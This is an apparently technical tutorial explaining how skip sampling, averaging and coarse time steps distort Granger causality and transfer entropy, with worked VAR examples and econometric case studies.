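# How sampling rate and temporal aggregation distort Granger causality and transfer entropy

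## What Granger causality and transfer entropy measure, and where the time step enters

Granger causality and transfer entropy are statistical measures of directed dependence between time series, which are quantities recorded repeatedly over time. Each measures how much the past of one series helps to predict another, beyond what the other's own past already allows. Granger causality comes from econometrics and usually uses linear regression, while transfer entropy comes from information theory and does not assume a linear relationship. Neuroscientists use both to study which parts of the brain influence which.

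Both measures use recorded data, which have a time step. Prices move between quarterly reports, and neurons fire between the frames of a brain scan, but the analyst has only the values at the recording times. A coarser time step can shrink a real influence until it is undetectable, make a one-way influence look mutual, or produce a spurious link, meaning a directed dependence in the recorded data that is absent from the underlying process. Time enters the definitions of both measures in three places.

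### Granger causality: comparing two predictions

The idea goes back to the mathematician Norbert Wiener. The economist Granger (1969) made it testable in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*. In his ideal definition, X causes Y if the best prediction of Y from all the information in the universe has a smaller error variance than the best prediction from all that information except X. Nobody can compute this, so he replaced the universe with a specified set of series, and the best predictor of any kind with the best linear predictor. With this restricted set, a missing series that drives both X and Y can make one appear to cause the other.

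For two series, the analyst fits two regressions. The own-past regression predicts Y from its last p values:

Y(t) = a₁Y(t−1) + … + aₚY(t−p) + e(t)

The full regression adds past values of X:

Y(t) = a′₁Y(t−1) + … + a′ₚY(t−p) + b₁X(t−1) + … + bₚX(t−p) + e′(t)

Granger causality from X to Y is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two error variances:

F(X→Y) = ln [ var(e) / var(e′) ]

F is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. It cannot be negative, because extra predictors never make the best fit worse, and it is zero when X's past does not improve the fit.

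A small example shows the arithmetic. Let X be white noise, a fresh random draw at every step with variance 1, and let Y follow

Y(t) = 0.5Y(t−1) + X(t−1) + n(t)

where n is a separate white noise, also of variance 1. From Y's past alone one can predict the term 0.5Y(t−1) and nothing more, so the error is X(t−1) + n(t), with variance 2. With X's past as well, only n(t) remains, with variance 1. So F(X→Y) = ln 2, or 0.693 nats. In the other direction F is zero, since nothing predicts a fresh random draw.

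A vector autoregression (VAR) consists of one such equation for each series, written in terms of the past of all the series. The coefficients describe how present values depend on past ones. The errors are uncorrelated across time steps but may be correlated between series within a step.

### Transfer entropy and the factor of two

The physicist Schreiber (2000), in *Measuring Information Transfer*, wanted a measure of exchange between systems that did not depend on a linear model. The obvious candidate, mutual information, is symmetric and so has no direction. Shifting one series in time gives it a direction of sorts, but two systems with a common history will still appear to exchange information. His remedy was to condition on the target's own past:

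T(X→Y) = H( Y(t) | past of Y ) − H( Y(t) | past of Y, past of X )

Here H is conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about Y(t) that remains given the quantities after the bar. One of Schreiber's tests used a row of simple chaotic systems, each coupled to its neighbour in one direction. At a certain coupling strength, the row settled into a pattern that repeated every two steps. The mutual information between neighbours was then one bit, but transfer entropy was correctly zero because no new information passed between them.

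For jointly Gaussian variables the two measures coincide up to a constant. The entropy of a Gaussian variable is half the logarithm of its variance plus a fixed term. The fixed terms cancel in the subtraction, which leaves

T(X→Y) = ½ ln [ var(e) / var(e′) ] = ½ F(X→Y)

Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009) proved this in general in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*. Their proof includes the case where X and Y are groups of variables, in which the determinant of the error covariance matrix replaces the variance. In the example above, T is half a bit, or about 0.347 nats.

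Comparing papers requires some care with units. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026), for instance, defines transfer entropy in bits and with a single past value of each series. Converting a transfer entropy in bits to a Granger causality in nats requires multiplying by 2 ln 2, about 1.386.

Because the two measures are equivalent for Gaussian data, a change of time step affects both in the same way. Barnett and colleagues note that for non-Gaussian data, a nonzero Granger causality still generally implies a nonzero transfer entropy, but transfer entropy can also reflect nonlinear dependence that a linear regression misses. Transfer entropy is harder to estimate, however, and binning the data and counting often converges to the wrong answer. The large-sample distribution is known for Granger causality, which makes significance testing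 routine, but in 2009 Barnett and colleagues knew of no comparable general result for transfer entropy.

### Two directed parts and a same-time part

A VAR allows a fuller accounting. The econometrician John Geweke showed in 1982 how to split the total dependence between two series into three terms, and Ding, Chen and Bressler (2006), in *Granger Causality*, write the split out for two variables:

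total = F(X→Y) + F(Y→X) + F(X·Y)

The last term is same-time dependence, which the literature calls instantaneous causality. It equals −ln(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the two series' errors within one step. A correlation of 0.5 gives 0.288 nats. In the worked example the errors are independent, so this term is zero and the X→Y term makes up the entire total of 0.693 nats.

Same-time dependence has no direction. Ding and colleagues suggest that it may come from a source outside the pair, such as a common input. Granger wrote in his abstract that apparent instantaneous causality often comes from slowness in recording information or from leaving out relevant variables. Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *One Thing Leads to Another*, a tutorial on finding causes in time series, still call same-time dependence a frequent sign that the sampling rate is too low.

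### Sampling interval, history length and prediction horizon

Nothing in these formulas mentions seconds. They count steps, and the analyst's settings decide how much time those steps cover.

The sampling interval is the time between recorded observations. Suppose that the process in the example runs at a native time step of one unit, but someone records only every second value. The best available prediction of Y(t) now starts from t−2:

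Y(t) = 0.25Y(t−2) + 0.5X(t−2) + [ X(t−1) + 0.5n(t−1) + n(t) ]

The recording omits X(t−1), the strongest influence on Y(t), so that influence now counts as noise. The error variance is 2.5 without X and 2.25 with it. F falls from 0.693 to 0.105 nats, a drop of about 85%, even though the system has not changed.

History length is the number of past observations the predictor may use. Multiplied by the sampling interval, it gives the span of past time the analysis covers. An electrical brain recording at 250 samples a second has an interval of 4 milliseconds, so ten past values cover 40 milliseconds. The analysis will miss an influence that takes 60 milliseconds to arrive, unless the source changes slowly enough that its recent values carry information about older ones. Lowering the sampling rate without changing the history length lengthens the span but also coarsens the time resolution. At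 50 samples a second, the same ten values cover 200 milliseconds, but the record has no detail finer than 20 milliseconds.

Schreiber allowed the source and target histories to differ in length, with k past values of the target and l of the source, and observed that analysts usually prefer l = 1 to save computation. That choice can miss an influence with a delay longer than one step. Too short a target history can make an influence appear where none exists. Suppose Y(t) depends only on Y(t−2), and X is a noisy copy of Y from one step earlier, with no influence on Y. If the predictor includes only one past value of Y, X(t−1) improves the prediction of Y(t) because it carries information about the missing Y(t−2). Adding Y(t−2) to the predictor removes that improvement. *A framework for the local information dynamics of distributed computation* (2008) defines the correct transfer entropy as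 the limit of an infinitely long target history, because a shorter one risks counting information stored in the target as information transferred from the source.

That limit is out of reach with finite data, so published values belong to some finite history. *Concentration of empirical entropy and transfer entropy for non-regular chains* (2026) keeps the two apart, with one definition for blocks of k past values and another for the whole past. (It calls the whole-past version a transfer entropy rate, a name that other authors reserve for transfer entropy per unit of time.)

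The prediction horizon is how far ahead the analyst predicts. Most software predicts one recorded step ahead, so the horizon usually equals the sampling interval. Barnett and Seth (2016) work with horizons of any length in *Detectability of Granger causality for subsampled continuous-time neurophysiological processes*. In the worked example, with every value recorded, F falls from 0.693 nats at one step ahead to 0.105 at two and 0.024 at three.

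The value at two steps matches the one from recording every second value only because, in this example, the latest values of X and Y contain everything useful about the past. In general, a sparse record forces a longer horizon and also lacks the history between samples. Barnett and Seth separate these two losses by comparing the Granger causality of data sampled at some interval with that of the underlying continuous process, given its complete past, at a horizon equal to the interval.

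For this kind of continuous process, the "true" Granger causality is a curve over prediction horizons, and a single value of F is one point on it. F goes to zero as the horizon shrinks, because over a very short time each variable's own past predicts it almost perfectly. It also goes to zero at long horizons, where the past no longer helps prediction. If there is any influence, F peaks somewhere in between.

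Economic studies already report results by horizon. Dufour and Taamouti (2008), for example, measured dependence among US monetary and economic series at several horizons. Banks' nonborrowed reserves had a strong effect on the federal funds rate, the main US policy interest rate, one month ahead. Real gross domestic product had an economically important effect on that rate for the first three months, while the rate's effect on real gross domestic product lasted until month 16. A complete answer to whether interest rates affect output in these data therefore has to specify the horizon.

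### Predictive effect, mechanism and intervention

A positive F means that X's past improves the prediction of Y. It does not measure how strongly the mechanism connects X to Y, which is often what people want to know. Hu and colleagues (2011) criticized Granger causality for not tracking the coefficients of the model that generated the data. Barrett and Barnett replied in *Granger causality is designed to measure effect, not mechanism* (2013) that it was never meant to. As the worked example shows, F can change while the mechanism stays the same. If the variance of X rises from 1 to 3 and every coefficient is unchanged, F doubles from ln 2 to ln 4 because X now accounts for more of Y's variation. Recording X in different units changes its coefficient but not F.

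Their distinction also applies to coarse data. The figure of 0.105 nats correctly measures how well the sparse record predicts Y, but it is a mistake to read it as the strength of the connection.

Prediction also doesn't establish what would happen if someone intervened on X. For example, Schreiber analysed the heart rate and breath rate of a sleeping patient with apnoea, sampled twice a second, and found more transfer entropy from heart to breath than from breath to heart over a wide range of measurement resolutions. But he added that both signals might be responding to a common trigger.

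*Towards a robust approach to infer causality in molecular systems* (2025) reports a case in which transfer entropy and an intervention both indicated that X affects Y, but the intervention showed the effect on much shorter timescales than transfer entropy suggested. At longer timescales, an unobserved third variable was driving both X and Y. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) recommends using an interventional measure to establish causes, and transfer entropy only for sources already known to be causes.

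Butler and colleagues offer another kind of counterexample, a pair of deterministic equations in which X drives Y but Y does not drive X. Y's past contains enough information to compute X, so they conclude that a Granger test would report an influence from Y to X. As a criticism of the definition, this seems too quick. X in their example follows exactly from its own previous value, so Y cannot improve an ideal prediction of X, and Granger himself said that a series of this kind can have no cause but its own past. The false link appears only when the predictor of X is imperfect, as a linear one would be. Most applications do use linear predictors, so the warning still applies in practice.

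Granger already recognized in 1969 that whether a model needs same-time terms depends partly on the sampling period. Monthly data, he wrote, might show a simple lagged influence where quarterly data do not. He added that "a simple causal mechanism can appear to be a feedback mechanism" when the sampling period is too long to show the details. A page later, he formally defines feedback as each series causing the other. Barnett and Seth instead read the remark as referring to feedback within a single time step, which fits the surrounding paragraph. On either reading, the sampled data no longer show that the influence runs only one way.

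He also gave the example of an influence with a lag of one unit, which will look instantaneous in series sampled every two units. The worked example does not behave this way because its X has no memory. If X carried over from step to step, the skipped value X(t−1) would affect both the recorded X(t) and the recorded Y(t). Their errors would then correlate, and the sampled series would show same-time dependence that the process itself does not contain. An analyst who finds feedback or same-time dependence in quarterly data cannot tell from the fitted numbers alone whether monthly data would show it too.

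## Identify what the recording did: skipping or averaging

A monthly interest rate may be the rate on the last day of the month or the mean of the daily rates. The two series can look alike on a chart, but skipping days and averaging them distort Granger causality in different ways. An analyst therefore needs to know which was done before trying to predict the distortion.

Skip sampling keeps every k-th value and discards the rest. Averaging replaces each block of k values with its sum or mean. The choice between sum and mean doesn't affect F, because dividing a series by k rescales both error variances equally. Terminology is inconsistent across the literature. *Beauty and Ugliness of Aggregation over Time*, a survey, notes that "skip sampling", "end-of-period sampling" and "systematic sampling" all refer to keeping every k-th value, while "temporal aggregation" sometimes means averaging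 alone and sometimes covers both operations. Economists also distinguish stock variables, which have a level at a given moment, from flow variables, which accumulate over a period.

### What skipping does to the equations

Take a first-order VAR, in which every series depends only on the previous values of all the series:

v(t) = A v(t−1) + e(t)

Here v(t) is the column of current values, A is the matrix of coefficients, and the errors e(t) have covariance matrix Ω. Row i, column j of A holds the coefficient from series j to series i. If only every second value survives, v(t−1) is missing, but the same equation expresses it through v(t−2):

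v(t) = A² v(t−2) + e(t) + A e(t−1)

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Discovering Temporal Causal Relations from Subsampled Data*, repeat the substitution until it reaches the last recorded value:

v(t) = Aᵏ v(t−k) + [ e(t) + A e(t−1) + … + Aᵏ⁻¹ e(t−k+1) ]

The recorded series follow a first-order VAR again, with Aᵏ in place of A. The bracket is the new error. Each recorded step has its own k native errors and shares none with the next step, so the new errors are uncorrelated over time. Their covariance is

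Ω + A Ω Aᵀ + … + Aᵏ⁻¹ Ω (Aᵏ⁻¹)ᵀ

where ᵀ marks the transpose of a matrix.

An entry of Aᵏ is the sum of the coefficient products along all k-step routes from one series to another. In the previous section's example, the only two-step route from X to Y goes from X to Y and then from Y to itself, which gives the coefficient of 0.5. Routes can connect series that have no direct link, and routes of opposite sign can cancel. The covariance sum also usually has nonzero off-diagonal entries even when Ω has none, and these appear as same-time dependence. *Identifiability and Estimation of Structural Vector Autoregressive Models* (2017) covers processes that have same-time effects even before skipping, and finds that skipping confounds those effects as well as the lagged ones.

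If a group of series receives no influence from the others, skip sampling a first-order VAR cannot make the others appear to drive it. The coefficient matrix A has a block of zeros where those influences would be, and every power of A has zeros in the same block.

Processes with longer memory lack this protection. Stacking the last p values into one longer vector turns a VAR with p lags into a first-order VAR, but a sparse record contains only part of that vector. Elvira (2026), in *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems*, explains that skipping then generally produces a vector autoregressive moving-average (VARMA) process, in which present values depend on past errors as well as past values.

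### What averaging adds

Averaging produces a moving-average term even in the first-order case. Take a single series with coefficient a and sum its values in pairs, so that S(T) = v(2T) + v(2T−1). Applying the two-step equation to each value and adding gives

S(T) = a² S(T−1) + e(2T) + (1+a) e(2T−1) + a e(2T−2)

The last error, e(2T−2), belongs to the previous block and has already contributed to S(T−1). Consecutive errors of the summed series therefore share a shock and are correlated. In *Causal Discovery from Temporally Aggregated Time Series*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues derive the same structure for several series and any block length. The lagged matrix is Aᵏ, as with skipping, but the error mixes native errors from the current block and the one before.

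*Parameter Identification and Inference in Discretely Sampled or Temporally Aggregated Autoregressions* (Mlikota, 2026) gives the number of past errors in the recorded equation for a single series that depends on its last p values at its original time scale. With skipping, the number is p(k−1)/k, rounded down, and with summing, it is (p+1)(k−1)/k, rounded down. When p = 1, skipping gives none and summing gives one, but when p = 2 and k = 2, both give one. Because skipping can also produce a moving-average term, finding one in the data doesn't show that they were averaged.

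The extra term makes F harder to estimate. An exact VAR description of a VARMA process usually needs infinitely many lags, and Elvira warns that a finite fit can push the effect of the omitted lags into the coefficients it keeps, which creates spurious links or hides real ones. Links are also hard to identify from the coefficients of a directly fitted VARMA. Its autoregressive and moving-average parts can cancel, so Granger causality can be zero even when the coefficients are not, and a moving-average coefficient can create a link without any autoregressive one. A safer method represents the data as noisy observations of a hidden state and computes both error variances with the Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for tracking such a state. This gives F for the whole recorded history without cutting off the lags.

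Averaging can preserve information that skipping destroys. Keeping every second value of a series with coefficient 0.8 or −0.8 gives a record with coefficient 0.64, and if the two series have the same noise variance, their records are statistically identical. Sums of successive pairs still differ. If both series have variance 1, the sums have variance 3.6 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. Mlikota shows that skipping leaves this sign ambiguity at every even k for autoregressions of any order, and that summing removes it.

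### What to ask of a dataset's documentation

The main question is whether each value is a reading at one moment, a total or a mean. Gong and colleagues class interest rates, money supply and temperature as series usually obtained by skipping, and US nominal GDP as a total. These are only rough defaults, since publishers also release daily mean temperatures and monthly means of daily interest rates. The length of the averaging window also matters, because a logger that averages ten seconds out of every minute both averages and skips.

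The next check is whether all the series were recorded the same way. For example, a dataset may pair a month-end interest rate with total output for the month. Anderson, Deistler and Dufour (2017), in *On the sensitivity of Granger Causality to errors-in-variables, linear transformations and subsampling*, point out that two series may also be sampled at different moments, or values may be skipped in only one of them. Their analysis of skipping does not cover these cases, so a result for synchronized series may not apply to them.

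Misaligned time stamps can reverse the inferred direction of influence even when no data are lost. In an example from Anderson and colleagues, X responds to Y after two steps, but Y appears in the file three steps late. X's response therefore appears one step before the Y value that caused it, and a Granger test indicates that X leads. An analyst should find out whether each series is stamped with the start of a period, its end or the date of publication, and whether all the series follow the same convention.

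The documentation should also describe any smoothing, seasonal adjustment or filling of gaps, because a procedure that uses later values to compute earlier ones can put information about the future into the past. Some sensors smooth the signal themselves, a separate problem covered in the section on brain imaging. If the original fine-grained data still exist, recomputing from them is easier than correcting for the lost detail.

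In the four examples below, all noises are independent, and the figures assume unlimited data, so none of the effects comes from estimation error.

### Skipping creates a direct link

In a chain of three series, x is white noise, x drives y, and y drives z:

y(t) = a·x(t−1) + noise

z(t) = b·y(t−1) + noise

If the recording keeps only every second value, z(t) depends on y(t−1), which is missing, and y(t−1) depends on x(t−2), which is present. The only nonzero entry in the matrix A² is the one from x to z, which equals ab, so x appears to drive z directly. y looks unconnected because the x value that drives each recorded y value and the z value it drives are both missing. There is also no same-time dependence to reveal its connections.

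With a = b = 1 and unit noise variances, the native link from x to y is 0.693 nats and the native link from y to z is 1.099 nats. In the sparse record, the error variance for predicting z is 3 when x is excluded and 2 when it is included, so F from x to z is ln 1.5, or 0.405 nats.

Adding the past of y to the regression removes the apparent direct link from x to z in the full data but not in the sparse data, where the recorded y values are not the ones that carried the influence. Elvira calls this a hidden mediator, where x does affect z but the effect is mistaken for a direct one. Here y was measured, but at the wrong times, so an analyst would conclude that it plays no part even though the whole effect passes through it.

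Keeping only every third value, or fewer, removes all links. No route in this chain is longer than two steps and no series depends on its own past, so A³ is zero. The recorded errors are also uncorrelated.

### Skipping erases links in both directions

Two series influence each other through the matrix

A = [ 0.5  0.4 ; 0.4  −0.5 ]

with rows separated by the semicolon and unit noise variances. Natively, F is 0.184 nats in each direction. Two routes lead from the second series to the first in two steps. One passes through the first series and contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the other passes through the second and contributes 0.4 × (−0.5) = −0.2. They cancel, as do the routes in the other direction, so A² is 0.41 times the identity matrix. The error covariance at k = 2 is 1.41 times the identity, which leaves no same-time dependence. The series look wholly unrelated.

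The links return at k = 3, where A³ is 0.41 times A and F is about 0.028 nats in each direction. The links vanish again at k = 4 and at every even k after that.

More data at k = 2 would not help if the noise is Gaussian. Two unrelated series, each with coefficient 0.640 on its own past and unit noise, produce the same record, because 0.640 squared is 0.41 and their recorded error variance is also 1.41. Gong and colleagues, who give a similar matrix with entries of 0.6, point out that non-Gaussian noise makes the difference detectable. The recorded errors are then uncorrelated but still dependent, and recovery methods can use that dependence.

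Another of their matrices has coefficients 0.8 and −0.8 for the effect of each series on itself, and a one-way link of 0.5 from the second series to the first. Its square is 0.64 times the identity, so the lagged link disappears here as well. With unit noise, the recorded errors have a correlation of −0.23, so the influence is still detectable but its direction is not. This helps to explain a distinction that Barnett and Seth take from the signal-processing researcher Victor Solo. Ordinary or "weak" Granger causality uses only the source's past, while "strong" causality also uses its present value. Solo's result, as Elvira states it, is that strong causality survives skipping unless the series become independent, as they do in the example with cancelling routes. In the 0.8 example, it survives as same-time dependence.

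A link that disappears at a coarser time step is not necessarily an artefact of the finer step. *Measuring the Arrow of Time* (2026) makes the same point about a different measure of directional structure, and recommends comparing the observed drop with the drop the fitted model predicts. In its simulated fast system, summing over five periods reduced the measure per period to 0.106 times its original value. In a slow system, summing over two periods raised it to 1.19 times the original, and it declined only when more periods were summed.

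### Skipping reverses the stronger direction

In this pair, Y responds strongly to X after one step, and X responds weakly to Y after three:

y(t) = 0.8·x(t−1) + noise

x(t) = 0.4·y(t−3) + noise

Both noises have variance 1. The table gives the error variances and Granger causalities, in nats, using the whole recorded past.

| Values kept | Y from own past | Y from both pasts | X→Y | X from own past | X from both pasts | Y→X |
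|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.640 | 1.000 | 0.495 | 1.160 | 1.000 | 0.148 |
| Every second | 1.640 | 1.640 | 0 | 1.160 | 1.160 | 0 |
| Every third | 1.825 | 1.818 | 0.004 | 1.291 | 1.000 | 0.255 |

With all values present, X→Y is more than three times as strong as Y→X. Keeping every third value discards x(t−1), the only direct influence on Y. The remaining X→Y influence comes from x(t−9), the third recorded lag, through a nine-step route back and forth between the series with a combined coefficient of 0.082. An analyst who used only one or two recorded lags would find exactly zero for X→Y.

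The lag of the slow influence equals the sampling interval, so y(t−3) is now the previous recorded value. The error variance of X given both pasts therefore stays at 1. The error variance of X given only its own past rises from 1.160 to 1.291, because x(t−4), which helped predict X, is no longer recorded. F from Y to X therefore increases by about 70%, even though the mechanism is the same and the record contains less data.

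If the recording keeps every second value, the two recorded series are independent, because both delays are odd and the even-numbered values of each series therefore depend only on the odd-numbered values of the other. As the recording gets coarser, the analyst would see a strong influence from X to Y, then no influence, then an influence from Y to X.

### Averaging produces false feedback

For the last example, let Y be a first-order series with coefficient 0.8, scaled so that Y itself has variance 1. (Its noise then has variance 0.36.) X is a delayed and slightly noisy copy:

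x(t) = y(t−1) + noise of variance 0.1

X has no influence on Y, so F from X to Y is zero at the original sampling rate. If we sum each series in pairs and predict each Y total from the previous Y total, the error variance is 1.734. Adding X's previous total as a predictor lowers it to 1.658, so F becomes about 0.045 nats.

X helps predict Y because Y's total combines an earlier and a later value without showing how much each contributed, and the later value is the better guide to what comes next. X's total for the same block contains a copy of the earlier Y value but not the later one. If X is high for a given Y total, more of that total probably came from the earlier value, so the next Y total will probably be lower. The regression therefore gives X a coefficient of −0.29, which an economist might read as X holding Y back.

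Longer histories do not remove the effect. With the whole recorded past of both series, the error variances are 1.708 and 1.652, and F is about 0.033 nats. Roughly a quarter of the one-lag figure came from the short history, and the rest comes from the summing. The false link is small next to the true one from Y to X, for which F is about 0.98 nats in the summed data. But a large sample would make the false link statistically significant, and reporting only its significance would suggest mutual influence. The summed series also have about 0.73 nats of same-time dependence, while the native series have none.

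*The Granularity Paradox* (2026) credits Tiao and Wei (1976) with showing that aggregation can make a one-way relationship look like feedback. It attributes this to aggregation compressing lagged relationships into a single step. In this example, compression explains the same-time dependence, but the false lagged link also requires that Y's total omits part of Y's state and that X carries some information about the omitted part.

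Summing in blocks of k is the same as taking a moving sum at every step and keeping every k-th result. In this example, the two steps together create a false link from X to Y, but neither does so alone. If every overlapping sum is kept, an analyst can work out Y's individual values from Y's own record as closely as desired, so X adds nothing. Skipping original values without summing them creates no false link because this is a first-order VAR in which Y receives nothing from X.

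### When an absent influence stays absent

Anderson and colleagues look for general conditions under which "X does not Granger-cause Y" remains true after the data are altered. They study stationary processes, whose statistical properties do not change over time, and consider added noise, linear transformations and skipping in turn.

The effect of noise depends on which series it is added to. Independent noise on X cannot create a link from X to Y, however complicated the dynamics. Noise on Y almost always can, because Y's past then no longer fully reveals the state that drives its future, and X may carry information about that state. White noise on Y is harmless only in special cases, for example if the two series are independent or the true Y is itself white. When the noise is weak, F is roughly proportional to the square of the noise variance, so halving the variance cuts F to about a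 quarter. One of their examples adds noise of variance 0.75 to a Y whose own variance is 1.25. They prove only that this creates a false link. Its calculated size is about 0.0016 nats, too small to detect without a very long recording.

A linear transformation preserves whether X Granger-causes Y if each new Y value combines only present and past values of Y, and if the whole transformation can be undone using only present and past values of the new series. The new X may mix in past values of both series. Mixing X into the new Y, however, can create a false link. If X and Y are unrelated white noises of equal variance, adding half of X's previous value to Y creates a link of ln 1.25, or 0.223 nats. A suitable mixture can also hide a real link completely. Anderson and colleagues use this to correct Barnett and Seth's 2011 claim that any invertible filter leaves Granger causality unchanged.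 Barnett and Seth later found that filtering can change the size of F when the prediction horizon is longer than one step, even if the filter treats each series separately.

The safe case covers only transformations that one can undo without future values. This excludes pure delays, such as the late-arriving Y described earlier, and block averages, because the discarded sums cannot be recovered.

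For skipping, Anderson and colleagues give a counterexample but no general condition. In the counterexample, Y depends on its previous value and its previous error, and X contains a weighted sum of Y's past errors, with smaller weights on older ones. When every value is recorded, Y's own past is enough to reconstruct those errors, so X adds nothing to the prediction of Y. When only every second value is kept, Y's past is no longer enough, and X improves the prediction. (The constant printed as 15/8 in the calculation should be 15/4, but the conclusion still holds.) The result contradicts Solo's 2007 claim that absent influences stay absent under skipping.

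They come closest to a positive result with fast sampling. If a continuous process has almost no variation above some cut-off frequency, sampling at more than twice that frequency preserves nearly all of its information, so they expect any false link to be small, though they do not prove a bound. The argument also requires knowing how the process behaves above the cut-off, which cannot be learned from a record that is already too sparse.

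## Estimate the likely distortion in aggregated data: the econometric results

Economists rarely choose the time step of their data. When a statistical office publishes output quarterly, researchers must decide how far to trust a Granger test on those figures. Econometric work since the early 1970s gives some idea of how large the distortions from temporal aggregation tend to be and how often they are statistically significant.

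### Stocks, flows and mixed pairs

Quarterly figures for stocks, such as government debt, wealth and inventories, are usually single readings, while those for flows, such as income, sales and investment, are totals over the quarter.

A stock variable published as a period average, such as a monthly average exchange rate, counts as a flow for a Granger test. In *Temporal Aggregation and Structural Inference in Macroeconomics*, Christiano and Eichenbaum (1986) compared monthly versions of the yen–dollar exchange rate from 1974 to 1986. Changes in the end-of-month rate were almost uncorrelated from one month to the next (0.10, with a standard error of 0.08), but changes in the monthly average had a correlation of 0.34. In *Temporal Aggregation and Structural Inference in Macroeconomics: A Comment*, James Stock (1987) explains that the change from May to June and the change from June to July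 both contain June's daily movements. This overlap produces a correlation of 0.25 even when the underlying series is a random walk, in which each change is independent of the others.

Many regressions pair a stock with a flow, such as inventories with sales. *Beauty and Ugliness of Aggregation over Time* reports a simulation of how this can distort tests for cointegration. Two series are cointegrated if each wanders without returning to a fixed level but some fixed combination of them does not wander. The simulated series were not cointegrated, so a test at the 5% level should have found cointegration in 5% of samples. With 50 observations at intervals of 12 native steps, the simplest test found it in 5.2% of samples after skipping in both series, 0.6% after averaging in both, and 58.5% after averaging in one and skipping in the other. A version of the test with four lagged terms brought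 the last rate back to 5.2%, so the mixed pair does most harm when the model has too few lags.

Ghysels and Miller found in *Testing for Cointegration with Temporally Aggregated and Mixed Frequency Time Series* that recording all series the same way generally reduces these errors. For example, an analyst with daily interest rates and quarterly output totals cannot recover daily output from the totals, but can average the interest rates over each quarter. This makes the two series consistent, but the problems caused by averaging itself remain.

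### How averaging makes one-way influence look mutual

In a 1971 article on approximating continuous-time relationships with discrete data, the econometrician Christopher Sims warned that aggregation can create false feedback. Christiano and Eichenbaum explain this as an omitted-variable problem. The record lacks details of Y's past, and X's past stands in for them, as in the previous section's averaging example.

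In 1982 William Wei studied both recording methods, using Geweke's three-part split of total dependence. Rajaguru, O'Neill and Abeysinghe (2018), in *Does Systematic Sampling Preserve Granger Causality with an Application to High Frequency*, summarize his results for stationary series. Averaging could make a one-way relationship two-way, while skip sampling kept it one-way but weakened it as the interval grew. The counterexample from Anderson and colleagues shows that skip sampling does not keep the relationship one-way for all stationary series. Skip sampling may still harm detection less than averaging does. Rajaguru and colleagues also cite simulations from 1995 in which averaging was two to ten times more likely than skip sampling to miss a real influence.

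Rajaguru and Abeysinghe (2012), in *The distortionary effects of temporal aggregation on Granger causality*, calculate the size of the false link. In their one-way model, Y drives X:

y(t) = a·y(t−1) + noise

x(t) = c·y(t−1) + 0.5·x(t−1) + noise

They sum both series over 3, 12 or 60 months and predict each total from the previous totals. The table uses c = 0.5 and unit noise variances. The coefficients are theirs, and the values of F, in nats, follow from the same formulas.

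| Months per total | False coefficient, a = 0.8 | False F(X→Y), a = 0.8 | False coefficient, a = 0.95 | False F(X→Y), a = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.15 | 0.021 | −0.21 | 0.038 |
| 12 | −0.23 | 0.017 | −0.83 | 0.082 |
| 60 | −0.07 | 0.001 | −1.06 | 0.022 |

Rajaguru and Abeysinghe conclude that the distortion is generally worst when the aggregation period is just longer than the true causal lag, which is one month here. F fits this pattern when a = 0.8, but when a = 0.95 it more than doubles between quarterly and annual totals. Moving from quarterly to annual data can therefore make false feedback worse if the driving series is very persistent. If a is zero, the false link disappears at every level of aggregation, because the detail about Y's past that aggregation removes no longer helps to predict Y's future.

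The false link is small. In the quarterly totals with a = 0.8, the true link from Y to X is about 0.475 nats, more than 20 times as large. But in simulations with 480 months of data, Rajaguru and Abeysinghe found the false link significant at the 5% level in 45% of samples after quarterly summing, and in 13% after annual summing, mainly because only 40 observations remained in the annual data.

As a rough guide, a false link that depends on one coefficient has an even chance of being significant at the 5% level when F times the number of observations reaches 3.84. That takes about 183 observations when F is 0.021 nats and about 47 when F is 0.082 nats.

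### Missed links and reversed signs

Aggregation can also hide real feedback. Rajaguru and Abeysinghe simulated pairs of series that influence each other but have no direct effect on their own next values. When the coefficient from X to Y was 0.2, a test on 160 quarterly totals detected X's influence in only 11% to 14% of samples. If Y's influence on X was strong, an analyst would usually report a one-way relationship. In annual totals, the detection rate was about 5%, the rate expected by chance.

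Aggregation can also reverse the sign of a coefficient. With a coefficient of 0.8 from X to Y and −0.95 from Y to X, the quarterly totals give a coefficient of −0.39 from X to Y, so an economist would wrongly conclude that X lowers Y.

Their empirical example comes from Singapore, where from 1990 anyone buying a new car first had to win a certificate in a monthly auction. In monthly data up to 1999, the stock market index predicted the price of luxury-car certificates, but not the reverse. This is plausible, since a car auction has little effect on the stock market. The two series were cointegrated, so Rajaguru and Abeysinghe estimated how strongly each one responded to deviations from their long-run relationship. The index's response was −0.003 (standard error 0.007) in monthly data. With six-month averages it was −0.088 (standard error 0.044), which is significant at the 10% level. But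 there were only 16 six-month observations, and the response was not significant with five-month averages, so this is at best suggestive evidence that aggregation created a spurious response.

The negative sign is a useful clue, however. If the index really responded to certificate prices, it should move towards the long-run relationship, but a negative response moves it away. Rajaguru and Abeysinghe (2003) developed a rule that infers the true direction from such sign distortions, which they report works better with highly aggregated data. The rule applies only to cointegrated series. Aggregation preserves cointegration, and Stock proves this even for a stock variable observed at one moment and a flow variable averaged over a period.

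Massimiliano Marcellino drew the same contrast in 1999 between long-run properties, which aggregation preserves, and Granger causality, which it does not. *Beauty and Ugliness of Aggregation over Time* describes his example, the Canadian 10-year bond yield and 90-day deposit rate. The two rates were cointegrated at every time step he tried. In monthly data, past changes in the short rate helped to predict the long rate. In quarterly data they did not, whether he kept every third month or averaged the months in each quarter. In half-yearly data, the long rate responded to departures from the long-run relationship, so the short rate again helped to predict it.

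### Skip sampling series with unit roots

A series with a unit root accumulates its shocks and has no fixed level to return to. Share prices are the usual example. Analysts generally take differences of such a series before running a Granger test, and this changes the effect of skipping. If the record keeps every third value, the difference between neighbouring values is

z(t) − z(t−3) = [z(t) − z(t−1)] + [z(t−1) − z(t−2)] + [z(t−2) − z(t−3)]

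Keeping only every kth observation of the levels and then differencing is the same as summing the changes at the original sampling rate over each interval, and it can create false feedback just as averaging does.

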